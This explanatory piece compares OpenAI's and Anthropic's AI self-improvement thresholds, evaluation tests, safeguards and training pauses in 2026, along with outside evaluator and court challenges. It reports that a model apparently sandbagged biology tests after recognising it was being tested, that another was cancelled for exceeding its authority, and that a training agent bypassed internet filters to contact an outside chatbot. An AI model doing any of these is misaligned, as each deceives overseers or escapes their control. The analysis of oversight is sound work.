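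None of the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, reached the High level for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model released outside the company to reach it, though an internal model may have done so earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. OpenAI used five tests in two stages, initial and secondary.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
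| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and beat reference solutions on new examples |

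thezvi calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and would like OpenAI to show more curiosity about why some scores fell. He thinks the tests are good enough only in combination with the company's experience of using the models internally.

All five tests give the model a goal that someone else has chosen. They measure an engineer's skills, which suits the definition of High. The debugging test comes closest to research judgement, but somebody has already noticed that the experiment failed. None of the tests measures how well a model decides which idea deserves a week of computing, which was the main weakness of the agents in the NeurIPS experiment. The definition also concerns how much a model helps every researcher at OpenAI, so the company has to estimate that from how well the model does the test tasks, relying partly on internal experience that outsiders can't examine.

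The difference between the two models looks small in other respects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model, including for technical work. A laboratory with a fixed budget might get more from five copies of Sol than from one copy of Astra, at least on research that divides into separate tasks. OpenAI could account for this by also rating, as a group, all the agents it can afford to run.

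GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was in a test, and thezvi suspects that it held back on some biology questions as a result. He infers this from mixed results, without direct proof. If GPT-6.2 Astra also held back on the self-improvement tests, those scores understate its ability.

### What a threshold requires

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High can be released only with adequate safeguards, and a model rated Critical must have them during development as well. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI began offering to paying ChatGPT users a week after Astra's launch also meets the High threshold for self-improvement.

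For this category, release is a poor time to begin protection, because a model can speed up research or corrupt it as soon as the laboratory's staff start using it, which is usually before customers do. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The models that staff use internally arguably need at least as high a bar.

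OpenAI has gone beyond what High requires. With GPT-6 Astra, it began encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and running an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines to exploit a planted weakness during hard hacking tasks.

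OpenAI introduced these protections because GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. A model gets that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a broad goal. Either ability would help an agent take compute, so the protections also limit resource-seeking indirectly.

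The 2025 framework has no threshold for resource-seeking. It lists autonomous replication and long-range autonomy only as research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests, and it omits persuasion. A model could therefore become much more willing to seek money or influence without moving up a level in any category, as long as its ability to cause the listed harms stayed the same. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority, but it made that decision under its separate standards for safety and alignment.

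Anthropic's early-warning threshold requires a doubled pace, while the comparable part of OpenAI's Critical definition requires a fivefold speed-up. The baselines differ, but a laboratory at twice its old pace could meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining well short of OpenAI's. If its pace then doubled every year, it would reach five times its old pace in about 16 months.

| Limit | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows |
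|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An effect like an able engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or generational progress in a fifth of the time | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic's early-warning threshold | A doubled pace, substantially due to AI | Anthropic | No automatic pause |

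Anthropic declared its threshold met in November, but AI may not have caused all of the doubling. thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now about even, so some of Anthropic's faster growth may have come from catching up. The threshold also depends on how much of the doubling AI caused, and any part that came from catching up reduces that share.

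Both companies also make allowances for competition. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two companies' best models are level on the index, so Anthropic could say it has no such lead.

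### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but not because a model had crossed a self-improvement threshold. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and delayed its largest training run until the end of the month. In September, an agent in training bypassed internet filters and contacted a public chatbot. Training of the company's most advanced models was still on hold at the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable.

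GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, so the second pause can't have delayed OpenAI's next flagship by much. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop when agents break out of their limits. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because AI was speeding up research, since it would then be giving up an advantage just as it gained one. Such a speedup could also be harder to detect than a break-in, which has a victim and a date, because it may be visible only in months of internal data.

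In a report on misalignment quoted by Engadget, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI did not commit to a date or a measurement at which it would slow down.

### What outside evaluators can change

Outside testing can change the assessment of what a model can do. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside group, found both gains and losses. The disagreement had little effect on the release because OpenAI already applied strong safeguards to both models, but it would matter much more for a model close to a threshold.

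METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is weak evidence, because a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it.

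The review also found that Anthropic had considered the danger from full automation but had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. Six months later, METR estimated that this had probably happened at Anthropic. The review had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. But METR depended on Anthropic for confidential material and had no power to delay a model. A company can still go ahead after an evaluator in that position shows that its argument is poor.

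Some people have asked courts to impose stronger limits. Florida's attorney general has petitioned a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that nonprofits in California filed a complaint in November against five groups of developers. The nonprofits want to bar the development or release of more capable systems, and to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. That last demand would make the distinction between assisted and autonomous improvement a legal one, and a judge would have to decide whether Anthropic's research is autonomous when Claude "leads" a quarter of it while people supervise.
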